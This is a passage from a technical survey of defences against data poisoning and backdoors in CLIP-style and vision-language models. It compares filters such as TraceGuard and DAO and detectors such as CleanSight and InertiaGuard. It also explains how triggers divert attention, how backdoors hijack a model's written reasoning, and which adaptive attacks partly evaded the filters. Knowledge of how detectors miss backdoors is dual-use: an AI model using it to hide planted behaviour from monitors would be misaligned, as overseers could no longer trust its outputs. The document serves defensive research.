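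A suitable experiment could train CLIP-style models of three sizes on 1 million, 10 million and 100 million pairs from the same source, with 0, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 poisoned pairs. Every count, and a poisoning rate of 0.01%, would then occur at all three corpus sizes. Three runs per combination would produce 108 models. All of them should train for the same number of epochs, so that each poisoned pair is used equally often. Larger corpora would then involve more updates, so some runs should repeat the comparison with equal numbers of updates.

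To test the third explanation, the researchers would run the grid twice, once letting the clean examples of the target concept grow with the corpus and once holding them at 1,000. They would need to include both a backdoor and targeted poisoning, since only targeted poisoning has to compete with clean examples of its concept. If success depended on the poison rate in every condition, the fixed-share hypothesis would be right. If it depended on the number of poisoned examples for backdoors but on the ratio of poisoned to clean concept examples for targeted poisoning, the language-model results would hold for backdoors and Nightshade's for targeted poisoning.

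## Filtering poisoned examples before training

A few hundred poisoned examples can be enough to attack a model trained on millions, so a filter has to find them without discarding much clean data. Image–caption data has no class labels to sort by, but a defender can check whether a caption fits its picture and whether an example has similar neighbours in both modalities. The pictures most similar to a photograph of a dog, for example, should have captions similar to its own.

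### Checking each caption against its picture

The simplest check is Yang and colleagues' filter, which discards image-caption pairs with low CLIP similarity. In *When Modalities Fail to Tango*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this filter on 3 million pairs, using nine backdoor attacks and a poison rate of 0.5%. To catch every poisoned pair, the filter also had to discard 29% to 65% of the clean ones. Web captions often describe their images badly, so many clean pairs score as low as poisoned ones.

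Their own method, CASCADE, allows for pictures that are hard to match with any text. Part of a captioning model predicts a text vector t̂ from the picture's vector x, and the filter compares it with the vector t of the actual caption:

$$\Delta=\big|\cos(x,\hat t\,)-\cos(x,t)\big|$$

A large Δ usually means the caption fits the picture much worse than the predicted text does. A second stage takes the 100 pairs with the largest Δ and searches the ambiguous pairs for similar captions, since an attacker's captions tend to describe the same target. With both stages, removing all the poisoned pairs meant also discarding an average of 5.8% of the clean pairs. Training on the filtered data reduced the average attack success rate from 80.4% to 0.1%.

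CASCADE also has a statistical guarantee that limits the share of poisoned pairs it misses. The guarantee assumes that the 100 reference captions are representative of the poison, but the method picks them because they fit their pictures badly. The lowest poison rate in the reported tests is 0.3%. At a rate of 0.01%, or 300 of 3 million pairs, harmless mismatched pairs could easily supply most of the 100 reference captions.

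### Why clean-label poison passes

In a clean-label backdoor, each caption fits its picture. The evidence of poisoning is that many pictures with similar captions share the same trigger, which a filter can't detect by examining one pair at a time. When Chen and colleagues used only the first stage of the CASCADE filter, a clean-label attack still succeeded 36.7% of the time. Adding the second stage, which compares captions across pairs, reduced this to 0.8%.

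*Shadowcast* changes how the encoder represents an image, which in principle should reduce the image's similarity to its caption, but the drop is too small to distinguish from the ordinary variation among clean pairs. *TraceGuard* compares two filters that check each pair individually: one based on CLIP similarity, and VDC, which uses a vision-language model to look for contradictions between image and caption. The table shows how much of the poison each filter removed.

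| Attack | CLIP similarity | VDC |
|---|---|---|
| Visible patch, wrong caption | 97.4% | 98.4% |
| One chosen image, wrong captions | 100.0% | 32.0% |
| Shadowcast | 0.0% | 14.0% |
| MP-Nav | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CBV | 7.6% | 8.0% |

The similarity filter discarded about 5% of the clean pairs in each of these tests, and VDC discarded between 11% and 31%. Both still missed nearly all the poisoned examples in the last three attacks.

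### Isolated examples in a trained model

Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, look for pictures with unusually few close neighbours. The defender first trains a CLIP model on the suspect data, then takes random batches of 2,048 pairs and compares each picture's vector with the other vectors in its batch. Let d_k(q) be the distance from picture q to its k-th nearest neighbour, with k usually set to 16, and let N_k(q) be its k nearest neighbours. One version of the score is

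$$\text{score}(q)=\frac1k\sum_{o\in N_k(q)}\frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}$$

A score well above 1 means q lies in a sparser region than its neighbours do. A variant, DAO, also accounts for the number of directions in which the data varies locally.

Poisoned pictures stand out because the model has learned to react strongly to the trigger, which moves them away from the clean pictures. At a poison rate of 0.01%, a batch contains about 0.2 other poisoned pairs on average, so the 16 nearest neighbours of a poisoned picture are nearly all clean and far away. This scarcity can't be the whole explanation, because detection remained almost perfect at a poison rate of 5%, when a batch contains about 100 poisoned pairs. Huang and colleagues observed that the poisoned region is also less dense than the clean ones. At 10%, DAO became much less reliable until they raised k, the number of neighbours, to 256.

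With a ResNet-50 image encoder, DAO could catch 95% of the poison for seven of nine attacks while flagging at most 0.3% of clean pairs. Catching the same share meant flagging 4.3% of clean pairs for an attack with several triggers and targets, and 11.5% for a clean-label backdoor. DAO was much weaker with a vision transformer as the encoder, where catching 95% of the clean-label poison meant flagging 80% of clean pairs. But the defender chooses the encoder, so they can filter with ResNet-50 and then train a different model on the remaining data.

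A defender doesn't know which threshold will catch 95% of the poison, so Huang and colleagues removed the 10% of pairs with the highest scores and retrained. The attack success rate fell to 0.6% or less for seven of the attacks, and to 9.6% and 15.0% for the other two. Clean accuracy dropped by at most one percentage point. Scoring the data takes about 15 minutes on four A100 processors, but training the first CLIP model takes about 100 processor-hours, and retraining takes roughly as long.

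Removing 10% of the data probably did so little harm because some of it was useless. Many high-scoring pictures were notices that an image was no longer available, still paired with the original captions. The filter also found 798 similar pictures with the same caption about a birthday cake. Huang and colleagues reconstructed a pattern from these pictures, and adding it to other pictures made their model choose the cake caption 92.4% of the time. The same procedure worked much less well for an ordinary caption about a shark, so the dataset seems to have contained an unintentional backdoor.

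Later comparisons give very different results for this detector. Chen and colleagues report that DAO can catch all the poison while flagging 7.9% of clean pairs on average. *TraceGuard* reports that the detector removed only 7.4% of the poison on average, and 4.8% for a visible patch, which is no better than random removal. One possible reason is that the detector needs vectors from a model that has learned the trigger, and vectors from another model might not reveal it. But Chen and colleagues' figures are also inconsistent. For one attack, they say DAO caught all the poison while flagging 3.3% of clean pairs, which implies an AUROC of at least 0.967, but they list 0.845. Huang and colleagues' original tests are therefore the best evidence for how well the method works on CLIP backdoors.

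### What a successful attack can't hide

An attacker can make each poisoned pair look ordinary. *TraceGuard* starts from a property that is harder to disguise, which is that the poisoned examples must together change what the model learns. Let J measure how strongly a model shows the attacker's behaviour. The poison then increases J by

$$\Delta J=R+\varepsilon\sum_z I(z)$$

where ε is the poison rate, I(z) is the combined effect of the poisoned examples that share a pattern z, and R is whatever this approximation leaves out. The pattern might be a trigger, a repeated phrase or a false link between two concepts. If the attack needs an increase of at least κ and R is smaller than κ, some shared pattern must have a positive effect. Its effect depends on how many poisoned examples share it and whether they push the model's weights in similar directions.

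The defender can't measure these effects without knowing which examples are poisoned, so the filter looks for relationships that they might leave in the data. It uses a ready-made CLIP model and doesn't train on the suspect data. The central measurement is neighbour support. For example i, let N_x(i) be the k examples with the most similar pictures, and let e_y be the text encoder's vector, scaled to length 1. Then

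$$S_{x\to y}(i)=\frac1k\sum_{j\in N_x(i)}\langle e_y(y_i),e_y(y_j)\rangle$$

is the average similarity between the example's caption and its visual neighbours' captions. Suppose the ten nearest pictures to a dog photo all show dogs. Their captions might have an average similarity of 0.7 to an honest caption but only 0.2 to one about a banana. Swapping pictures and text gives support in the other direction, S_{y→x}. These are two of the six features.

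| Feature | What it measures | Suspicious value |
|---|---|---|
| Image-to-text support | Whether similar pictures have similar captions | Low |
| Text-to-image support | Whether similar captions have similar pictures | Low |
| Neighbour disagreement | Whether following picture neighbours and then text neighbours leads to the same examples as the reverse order | High |
| Support gap | How much more similar an example is to its neighbours in one modality than in the other | High |
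| Phrase frequency | How often the example's most common phrase occurs in the dataset | High |
| Erasure gain | How much deleting one phrase improves image-to-text support | High |

No single feature is enough to catch every attack. If an attacker adds many similar pairs, these pairs may become each other's nearest neighbours and so have high support, but their repeated wording might reveal them. At a 5% false alarm rate, neighbour disagreement alone caught 90% of Shadowcast's poison, but the best single feature for BadCLIP caught only 28%.

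The mathematical argument doesn't guarantee that these features will reveal poison, because it concerns examples' effect on the model being trained, while the features come from a different model. The researchers compared the features with estimates of each example's influence on training. For one attack, correlations reached 0.76. For another, they ranged from −0.05 to 0.26, yet the filter still removed all the poison, so the theory only partly explains why the features work.

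### Choosing what to remove

The filter ranks all examples by each feature, then combines these rankings into five. It counts how many of the five place each example in the most suspicious 10%. A clean example with an odd caption may rank high in one by chance, but poisoned examples should often rank high in several.

The filter next picks the ranking whose top examples have the most support from the others, and decides where to cut it. For each of 11 possible shares p, from 1% to 70%, it calculates c(p), the average count above the cut minus the average below it. Among shares where c(p) is at least 1, it chooses the one with the highest value of

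$$p\,\big(c(p)-2\big)$$

Suppose c is 3.0 for a cut at 5%, 2.7 at 10% and 2.2 at 20%. The corresponding values are 0.05, 0.07 and 0.04, so the filter uses the 10% cut, which has the highest value.

This set is provisional. If many of its examples share a phrase that is rare elsewhere, every example with that phrase becomes a candidate for removal, including those below the cut. A small group at the top of a feature's ranking is also a candidate if the feature's values drop sharply after it. The filter removes the candidate group whose average count exceeds that of the remaining data by the most. If no group qualifies, it removes the provisional set. In the MP-Nav test, this refinement raised the share of poison removed from 5% to 100% and reduced the share of clean examples removed from 20.1% to 4.4%.

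### Results and failures

*TraceGuard* reports tests on 19 attack configurations, including attacks on CLIP, on image search and on models that answer in free text. The filter removed an average of 98.4% of the poison and 5.4% of the clean examples. VDC, the best of the other filters by this measure, removed 46.9% of the poison and 23.0% of the clean examples. After training on the data that TraceGuard kept, attack success was at most 1% in 13 configurations and at most 10% in 17. Two of those 17 attacks barely worked before filtering, including a version of CBV that succeeded only 4.4% of the time. Removing the same number of examples at random was much less effective. Against BadCLIP++, it left an attack success rate of 88.8%, compared with 4.2% for TraceGuard.

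Removing most of the poison doesn't always stop an attack. The filter caught 91.3% of the poison from ToxicTextCLIP, which works through captions, but the attack still succeeded 94.0% of the time. In a separate comparison, the attack succeeded 79.0% of the time when only the caught poison was removed, and 91.7% when the clean examples the filter had wrongly flagged were removed too. Each figure comes from one training run, but the difference suggests that false alarms can help an attacker by removing clean examples that compete with the remaining poison.

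False alarms can also change the balance of a dataset. The filter removed 5% to 10% of three datasets that contained no poison, and 20% of a mixture of four sources. Within the mixture, it removed 41% of the examples from one source and 6% from another. It always removes some examples, because it falls back on the 1% cut when it finds no clear group. A removal is therefore weak evidence of an attack, and a developer who applied the filter routinely could lose much of a particular source for no benefit.

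The researchers also tested attackers who knew how the filter worked and altered their poison to avoid it. For BadCLIP++ and MP-Nav, either the filter still caught the poison or the changes made the attack much weaker. A third attack, on image search, mostly avoided detection without becoming weaker. The filter removed only 12.7% of its poison, down from 100%, and the attack success rate after filtering rose from 1.6% to 16.5%. Hiding the shared patterns therefore doesn't always weaken an attack, contrary to what the theory suggests.

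### A worked example with 3 million pairs

Suppose a dataset has 3 million pairs and 300 of them are poisoned, as in Carlini and Terzis's smaller backdoor experiment. If TraceGuard performed exactly as it did on average, it would remove

$$0.984\times300\approx295$$

poisoned pairs and leave about five. It would also remove

$$0.054\times2{,}999{,}700\approx161{,}984$$

clean pairs, or about 549 for every poisoned one. Nobody could realistically inspect all the removed pairs by hand to recover the clean ones. About 2.84 million clean pairs would remain, which is still a large dataset, but the losses might fall heavily on rare subjects or on one source.

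Judging by the earlier CLIP experiments, five pairs would probably be too few for a backdoor but might be enough for targeted poisoning.

The table compares this outcome with what other measured rates would produce on the same dataset.

| Filter and measured rates | Poisoned pairs left | Clean pairs lost |
|---|---|---|
| TraceGuard, average of 19 configurations | 5 | 162,000 |
| TraceGuard, BadCLIP++ in the low-rate tests | 300 | 300,000 |
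| DAO, visible patch, set to catch 95% | 15 | 8,400 |
| DAO, clean-label backdoor, set to catch 95% | 15 | 343,000 |

The second row shows why the averages don't guarantee a good result. When the researchers varied the amount of BadCLIP++ poison, the filter discarded 10% of the data but missed all the poison at each of the four rates they tried between 0% and 5%. In the main test, it had caught all the poison from the same attack at a rate of about 0.3%, which is 30 times the rate in the worked example. The features depend on which other examples are in the dataset, so a new sample can change the result completely.

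The choice of encoder matters just as much. The filter caught all the BadCLIP++ poison with one CLIP encoder but only 1% with another. It also missed nearly all the poison from one attack when several were combined in one dataset. The average gives each of the 19 configurations equal weight, but a defender faces one dataset and perhaps one attack. The largest dataset tested had about 592,000 examples, so 3 million is also well outside the tested range.

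DAO looks much better against a visible patch, which Huang and colleagues tested at a poison rate of 0.01%. But it needs a model trained on the suspect data, and its advantage disappears for the clean-label backdoor. The DAO rows also assume a threshold that a real defender couldn't set precisely.

### What sound, video and robot data would require

The tests of CASCADE, DAO and TraceGuard used images and text, not audio, video or robot demonstrations. Adapting the filters to those kinds of data would take more than replacing the encoder.

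For speech, a trusted transcription model could be used to check each recording against its transcript. This would probably catch an attack that replaces the transcript with a fixed sentence. Emotion labels are harder to check because honest listeners disagree about them. A neighbour comparison might also group recordings by the wrong feature, as activation clustering did when it split speakers by gender. The filter would have to compare the words, the voice and the background sounds separately. A filter that relies on an unpoisoned encoder's vectors would probably miss a brief click used as a trigger, because the click barely changes them.

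A video filter would have to check that the caption matches the events and their order, and compare successive frames. A filter that averaged all the frames into one vector could easily miss the disappearing rider in the BadDreamer clips.

Robot demonstrations combine camera images, an instruction and a sequence of movements. A filter like neighbour support could find demonstrations with similar scenes and instructions, then measure whether the robot moved in a similar way. This might expose demonstrations in which the robot does not follow the instruction. However, a robot can often pick up a cup in several good ways, and demonstrations differ in speed and length, so the filter would have to compare what the movements achieve as well as their paths. If the poisoned demonstrations shared the same extra object and word, they might also become each other's neighbours and appear consistent.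 The defender would have to apply the same checks to videos generated by a world model, and to the actions inferred from them, if the original recordings cause harm only in that generated data.

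## Finding and removing backdoors after training

A filter can miss poisoned examples, and someone who downloads a finished model usually has no training data to filter. In either case, a defender can look for signs of a backdoor in the trained model or in how it handles each input.

### What a defender can inspect

Inspecting a model's weights is most informative when the defender has a trusted copy for comparison. If a supplier claims to have fine-tuned only the connector of a public model, a customer can check that the encoder and the language model match the official versions. Fine-tuning is expected to change the connector, so the comparison can't show whether those changes are harmless.

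Anyone who runs the model can also record its internal activity for a particular input, including the vectors that each layer produces and the attention weights. Each layer of a transformer has several attention heads, and each head gives every earlier token a weight that controls how strongly the model draws on it. A head's weights add up to 1, so more attention to one part of the input means less to the rest.

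The outputs include the answer, and whoever runs the model can also see the probability of every possible next token. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer.

An outside user of a closed model can read its answers and whatever reasoning the provider shows, and usually gets probabilities for a few likely tokens at most. They can't see the model's weights, activations or attention patterns. All five methods below need more access than this.

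### How a trigger diverts attention

Most of the backdoors in these studies produce a fixed output. A model can write the same sentence whenever it detects a trigger without using the question, so training may teach it to shift attention from the question to the trigger.

In the middle layers of a vision-language model, image tokens normally receive much less attention than the question. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models*, found that a trigger reversed this balance, which they called "attention stealing". The image tokens that received the most attention coincided with the trigger. When the researchers made the model spread its attention evenly over the image, the backdoor stopped working, even though the trigger was still in the picture. The shift in attention therefore seems to be part of how the backdoor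 works.

Liu, Fang and Cong (2026) found in *TCAP* that attention can also move away from the system instructions. These instructions set the model's role and the format of its answers, and the researchers also count the markers that separate parts of a conversation as part of them. In a few heads in the later layers, a trigger increased attention to the image and reduced attention to the system instructions. In a few others, it did the opposite. Liu and colleagues suggest that the first group helps the backdoor bypass safety limits. In their experiments, however, the instructions mostly concerned answer format, such as giving only an option's letter. The reduced attention may therefore only reflect that the attacker's output doesn't follow the required format.

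If fixed outputs cause the shift, the shift should be weaker when the attacker's output depends on the question. For example, a model with Zhong and colleagues' mismatch backdoor has to compare the question with the picture, so it can't ignore either. Neither group tested such a backdoor.

### Finding poisoned data after a first training run

Believe Your Eyes, or BYE, is a method for a provider that fine-tunes models on customers' data. As *Backdoor Cleaning without External Guidance in MLLM Fine-tuning* (2025) describes it, the provider first trains on the suspect data, then runs the trained model on the same examples and records its attention. If a_i is the attention that image token i receives, the score is the entropy

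$$H=-\sum_i a_i\log a_i$$

which is high when attention is spread out and low when it is concentrated. Suppose a head gives all its attention to an image of 576 tokens. Spread evenly, the attention has an entropy of log 576 ≈ 6.4. If it goes only to the four tokens that cover a small patch, the entropy is log 4 ≈ 1.4. The provider removes examples with unusually low entropy, without needing any clean data or labels.

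This should work less well when the trigger covers the whole image, because the model may then have to draw on all of it. TCAP instead measures how attention divides between the system instructions, the image and the question just before the model writes its first word. It relies mainly on the share that goes to the system instructions, which the customer can't alter.

For each head, TCAP fits a mixture of bell curves to these shares across the training set and looks for a small group that stands apart. It selects the 10 heads in the last eight layers with the clearest separation. It combines their votes on which examples look poisoned, giving more weight to heads that seem more reliable. The provider then removes the flagged examples and retrains the model.

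Liu and colleagues compared the two methods on three models of about 8 billion parameters each. The attacker could change only the data, and poisoned 10% of 6,218 science questions. The table shows how much of the poison each method caught and what share of the clean examples it wrongly flagged (the false-alarm rate). The false-alarm rates are calculated from the reported precision and the poison rate.

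| Model and trigger | BYE: caught | BYE: false alarms | TCAP: caught | TCAP: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5, patch | 96.1% | Under 0.1% | 100.0% | 0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT, patch | 7.4% | 13% | 99.8% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL, patch | 99.9% | 65% | 95.7% | 0.3% |
| InternVL2.5, whole-image blend | 0% | – | 96.7% | 0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT, whole-image blend | 14.3% | Nearly 100% | 97.7% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL, whole-image blend | 54.2% | 59% | 93.0% | 0.3% |

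BYE worked well only when the trigger was a patch and the model was InternVL2.5. In the worst case, it discarded almost all the clean examples and kept most of the poisoned ones, so the retrained model gave the attacker's output for every triggered image and got every ordinary question wrong. These results come from the paper on a competing method, but the failures with whole-image triggers fit the weakness in the reasoning behind BYE. The failures with patches on the two other models are more surprising, and suggest that a patch doesn't always concentrate attention.

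Three subtler image triggers were harder for TCAP to detect. It caught 70.2% to 99.4% of the poisoned examples, with false-alarm rates of up to about 1.4%. TCAP also worked on text triggers, and it separated poisoned from clean examples perfectly on all three models when the trigger was a greeting at the start of the question. When the trigger was a particular sentence structure, the retrained models gave the attacker's output 0% to 23.9% of the time.

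On Qwen3-VL, TCAP missed about 44 of the examples with a blended trigger, and the attack still succeeded 15.6% of the time after retraining.

TCAP runs without labelled examples, but choosing good settings for it may require them. With six heads instead of ten, its F1 score (which combines precision and recall) for one faint striped trigger fell from 89.7% to 1.4%. Using all layers instead of the last eight lowered it to 13.7%. Liu and colleagues could choose good settings because they knew which examples were poisoned, which a provider wouldn't know. When they varied the poison rate, they tested only 5% to 20%, so it is unclear how well a much smaller group of poisoned examples would stand out.

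### Removing the trigger's influence during use

Zhang and colleagues turned attention stealing into a defence called CleanSight, which doesn't retrain the model. It checks each input while the model is in use. For every head in three middle layers, it calculates

$$S=\frac{\text{attention to the image}}{\text{attention to the question}}$$

and compares the results with those from about 200 clean examples. If the ratios are too far from the clean average, CleanSight blocks the image tokens with unusually high attention from the remaining layers. The model then answers without them.

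CleanSight is designed to defend against an attacker who controls fine-tuning but can change only the parts of the model that fine-tuning normally updates, such as the connector. In the main tests, half of the 3,000 fine-tuning examples were poisoned. These tests covered six backdoors on LLaVA-1.5-7B, with two question-answering datasets and two captioning datasets. CleanSight reduced attack success rates from over 90% to below 5% in all 24 combinations of backdoor and dataset. In similar tests on Qwen3-VL models with 2 to 32 billion parameters, it reduced them from 100% to zero.

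The defence has to both check each input and find the right image tokens to remove. Removing 90% of the image tokens at random left the attack success rate near 100%. Pruning every input without checking it first stopped the attacks but cut accuracy on clean questions by 9 to 14 points.

The full method does less damage to clean performance, but accuracy on OKVQA, a set of questions that require outside knowledge, still fell by 4 to 13 points for four of the six backdoors. Zhang and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they call clean performance almost identical.

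They also lowered the poison rate. The table gives attack success rates before and after the defence. The counts assume the same 3,000 training examples as in the main tests.

| Poison rate | Poison count | Visible patch | Whole-image blend | Invisible trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,500 | 100% → 0% | 100% → 0% | 98.8% → 0% |
| 10% | 300 | 98.8% → 0% | 92.6% → 0% | 37.1% → 0.03% |
| 1% | 30 | 100% → 0% | 87.5% → 2.7% | 57.0% → 2.3% |
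| 0.1% | 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At a poisoning rate of 1%, CleanSight still detected at least 97% of triggered inputs, with false-alarm rates of 1% to 7%. At 0.1%, which amounted to only three poisoned examples, the attacks failed to create a backdoor. This doesn't show that the same rate would be safe in a larger dataset, where it would mean more poisoned examples.

Attackers who knew about CleanSight trained their backdoors to keep attention looking normal. This sometimes weakened the attack, and CleanSight still kept success rates to 7.4% or less. Zhang and colleagues argue that a backdoor can't fully hide the shift in attention without ceasing to work. That is plausible for backdoors that produce a fixed output, but the argument may be weaker for others. In their own tests, TrojVLM, which inserts a phrase into an otherwise accurate answer, was somewhat harder to stop, perhaps because the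 model still has to use the rest of the input.

### Training on altered copies of each image

*A Patch-based Cross-view Regularized Framework for Backdoor Defense* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method meant to stop a backdoor from forming during fine-tuning. The method can't repair a model already in use, but it doesn't require the developer to identify poisoned examples.

The developer trains on each image together with a copy in which a random patch is masked, shuffled or replaced with noise. A backdoored model should give almost the same fixed output for both versions, while ordinary descriptions should vary a little. The loss therefore penalises similar outputs:

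$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+\lambda_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{features}}+\lambda_2\mathcal{L}_{\text{similarity}}+\lambda_3\mathcal{L}_{\text{confidence}}$$

The first term is the ordinary training loss. The second keeps the internal vectors of the two versions close together, the third pushes their output probabilities apart, and the fourth discourages excessive confidence. The λs set the relative weights of the terms.

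Fang and colleagues tested a defence on three models against six backdoors at a 5% poison rate. On OpenFlamingo, it cut the attack success rate from at least 96.7% to between 27.1% and 58.6%. Results on the other two models were similar. The defence worked better than the older ones they tried, but the remaining success rates are still a serious problem.

Even without an attack, the defence lowered OpenFlamingo's CIDEr score for ordinary captions from 98.9 to 89.4 and roughly doubled the computation needed for training. The third term probably contributes to the loss in quality, because it penalises the model for giving the same answer when an irrelevant part of the picture changes, as a clean model often should.

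Captions were much worse when the poisoned training data used a visible patch or a blended trigger. The defended model scored 45.5 with the patch and 41.3 with the blended trigger, compared with less than 2 without the defence. Fang and colleagues present these as scores on clean images, but a backdoored model that could hardly caption clean images would be easy to notice. The scores may therefore partly reflect triggered images, which would make them a poor measure of ordinary performance.

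### Detecting hijacked reasoning

A backdoor can also act through a model's written reasoning. Given a photograph of a stop sign, the model may identify it correctly, write something like "wait, let me think" and then generate reasoning that supports the attacker's answer. Models without backdoors use similar words when they correct themselves, so the wording alone doesn't reveal the attack.

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Chain-of-Thought Hijacking in Backdoored Multimodal Large Reasoning Models*, present a detector called InertiaGuard. It interrupts the reasoning after each sentence and measures how probable each answer would be if the model had to answer immediately. Let p_i be these probabilities at point i, and let H_t be the entropy of the model's prediction for token t, which is high when many next tokens are plausible. The "belief inertia" of the text between points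 i and j is

$$\text{BI}(i,j)=\sum_{t\in(i,j]}H_t-D_{\text{KL}}(p_j\,\|\,p_i)$$

where the last term measures how much the answer probabilities changed. A low value means that the model reversed its answer while writing text that was almost predetermined.

Suppose 20 tokens of reasoning swap the probabilities of two answers from 0.98 and 0.02 to 0.02 and 0.98. The change measures about 3.7. If the average entropy per token is 0.4, as it might be in honest reasoning, the belief inertia is 8 − 3.7 = 4.3. If a learned script keeps the average at 0.05, it is 1 − 3.7 = −2.7. (These numbers are invented.)

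Zhang and colleagues prove that belief inertia can't be negative if a model's current answer probabilities already reflect its likely reasoning and it always writes its most likely next token. Under the first condition, if a model has a 90% chance of writing a sentence after which the attacker's answer has a probability of 0.98, it must already give that answer a probability of at least 0.9 × 0.98 ≈ 0.88. Real models don't meet that condition exactly, so Zhang and colleagues set the threshold from clean examples instead of using zero.

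Low belief inertia also occurs in honest reasoning, such as simple arithmetic, so the detector checks only stretches of text that depend on the image. It finds these by replacing the image with a black frame and measuring how much the next-token probabilities change. It then compares the lowest belief inertia in the text with the values from 50 clean examples of the same task. The threshold is meant to give 5% false alarms, but it depends on the two or three most extreme clean examples, so the actual rate could differ noticeably.

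The attacker has training access and releases the finished model. The tests covered four attacks on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, using two benchmarks related to the poisoned training data and two others. The table shows the average share of successful hijacks that each detector caught when set to a 5% false-alarm rate.

| Detector | Related benchmarks | Other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| InertiaGuard | 97.2% | 89.5% |
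| Separate vision-language model reading the image and reasoning | 90.6% | 35.3% |
| Separate language model reading the reasoning | 56.4% | 9.6% |
| CleanSight, adapted | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| TCAP, adapted | 1.8% | 3.1% |

The attention-based methods did no better than chance here. CleanSight measures attention before the reasoning begins, when a hijacked model still has to process the question normally. The test of TCAP was less fair, because TCAP is designed to filter datasets and the researchers applied it to single inputs. They also had to leave system instructions out of its calculation, since their attacks didn't use any.

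An outside user of a closed model could copy the approach in the second row if the provider showed the model's full reasoning. The approach worked fairly well on the related benchmarks but missed most hijacks on the others.

InertiaGuard assumes that a hijacked model's written reasoning starts out clean and then shifts to a different answer. The tests counted an attack as successful only if the text contained such a shift. They therefore don't show what happens when a trigger makes the model misread the picture from the beginning, in which case there might be no shift to measure. The main tests used multiple-choice questions. A version for open-ended answers also distinguished hijacked from clean reasoning well overall, but it caught fewer hijacks when the false-alarm rate was kept low.

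Attackers who knew about the InertiaGuard detector were best able to evade it when they spread the change of answer over several small steps. It caught 78.4% of those hijacks, compared with at least 87.0% for each of the four other evasion methods.

### What each method needs

The choice of method depends largely on the defender's role. A fine-tuning provider has the data and can retrain the model, while someone who downloads a model can only inspect it and control how it runs.

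| Method | When it acts | Access | Clean data | Triggers it can handle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BYE | After a first training run | Training data, attention | None | Small image patches, on some models |
| TCAP | After a first training run | Training data, attention | None | Image or text, visible or faint |
| CleanSight | During use | Attention, control of the model's layers | About 200 examples | Image, visible or invisible |
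| Patch-based training | During fine-tuning | Control of training | None | Image, with partial success |
| InertiaGuard | During use | Next-token probabilities, ability to rerun the model | 50 examples with reasoning | Image, visible or invisible |

TCAP is the only one of the five tested against text-only triggers. CleanSight would probably fail against them, because removing image tokens leaves a trigger word in the question. It also assumes that the encoder is the official one. If a compromised encoder misrepresents the image, the language model could describe the result with normal attention, and CleanSight could miss the attack. CleanCLIP targets compromised encoders more directly.

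BYE, TCAP and CleanSight can't work on a pure state-space model, which has no attention layers. They might work on a hybrid that has some, but their studies didn't test one. CleanSight would also need changes for models that use cross-attention, because these have no single set of attention weights covering both the image and the question.

Patch-based training doesn't use attention weights, and its tests included OpenFlamingo, which uses cross-attention. InertiaGuard could in principle work on any model that generates its reasoning one token at a time. A masked diffusion model would instead need the mask-based methods developed for it.

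None of the five is well suited to targeted poisoning, which has no trigger to attract the model's attention. A model that has learned that junk food is healthy may give that answer from the start, so InertiaGuard would have no reversal to detect. BYE and TCAP could help only if the poisoned training examples produced unusual attention, and patch-based training searches for fixed outputs, which a targeted attack doesn't need. Further training on correct examples of the attacker's chosen concept is more promising, as it was against Yang and colleagues' attack.
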